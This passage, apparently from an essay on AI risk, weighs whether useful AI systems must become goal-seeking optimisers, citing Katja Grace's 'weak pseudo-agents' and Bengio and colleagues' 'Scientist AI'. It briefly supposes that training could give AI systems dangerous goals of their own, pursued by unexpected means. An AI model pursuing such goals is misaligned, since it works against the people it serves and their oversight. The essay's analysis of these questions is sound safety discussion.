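The reply makes it plausible that many useful systems will adapt their actions to reach a result, but it doesn't show how widely they will search for ways to do so. In her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace describes a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through a system that also opens and closes the windows, to one that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She calls systems that reliably promote some goal without being much like utility maximisers "weak pseudo-agents".

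Grace's example is a household machine made up of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough of these it might tidy a house very well, but it wouldn't look for new ways to do so, and nothing would push it to become more consistent unless one of its reflexes happened to. Grace thinks commercial pressure could take machines only about this far, because buyers want machines that work out the steps for themselves but don't pursue a badly stated goal by unexpected means.

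A tidying machine that runs on reflexes is a counterexample to the claim that a useful machine must end up as a utility maximiser, though it may be hard to build. Someone would have to write or train a reflex for every arrangement of furniture, and a machine that could plan would probably do better in an unfamiliar house. In tests, a language model fetched a key to open a locked door, but often fetched it when there was no door. This suggests that real systems can mix adaptation with habit.

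In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that current training methods may well produce AI systems with dangerous goals of their own, but that capable AI does not have to pursue goals. They propose building a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate how probable various answers are, without acting to bring anything about. A user could still repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve some goal, and carry out each answer. Even if the system alone was not an optimiser, the user and the system together would then be one.
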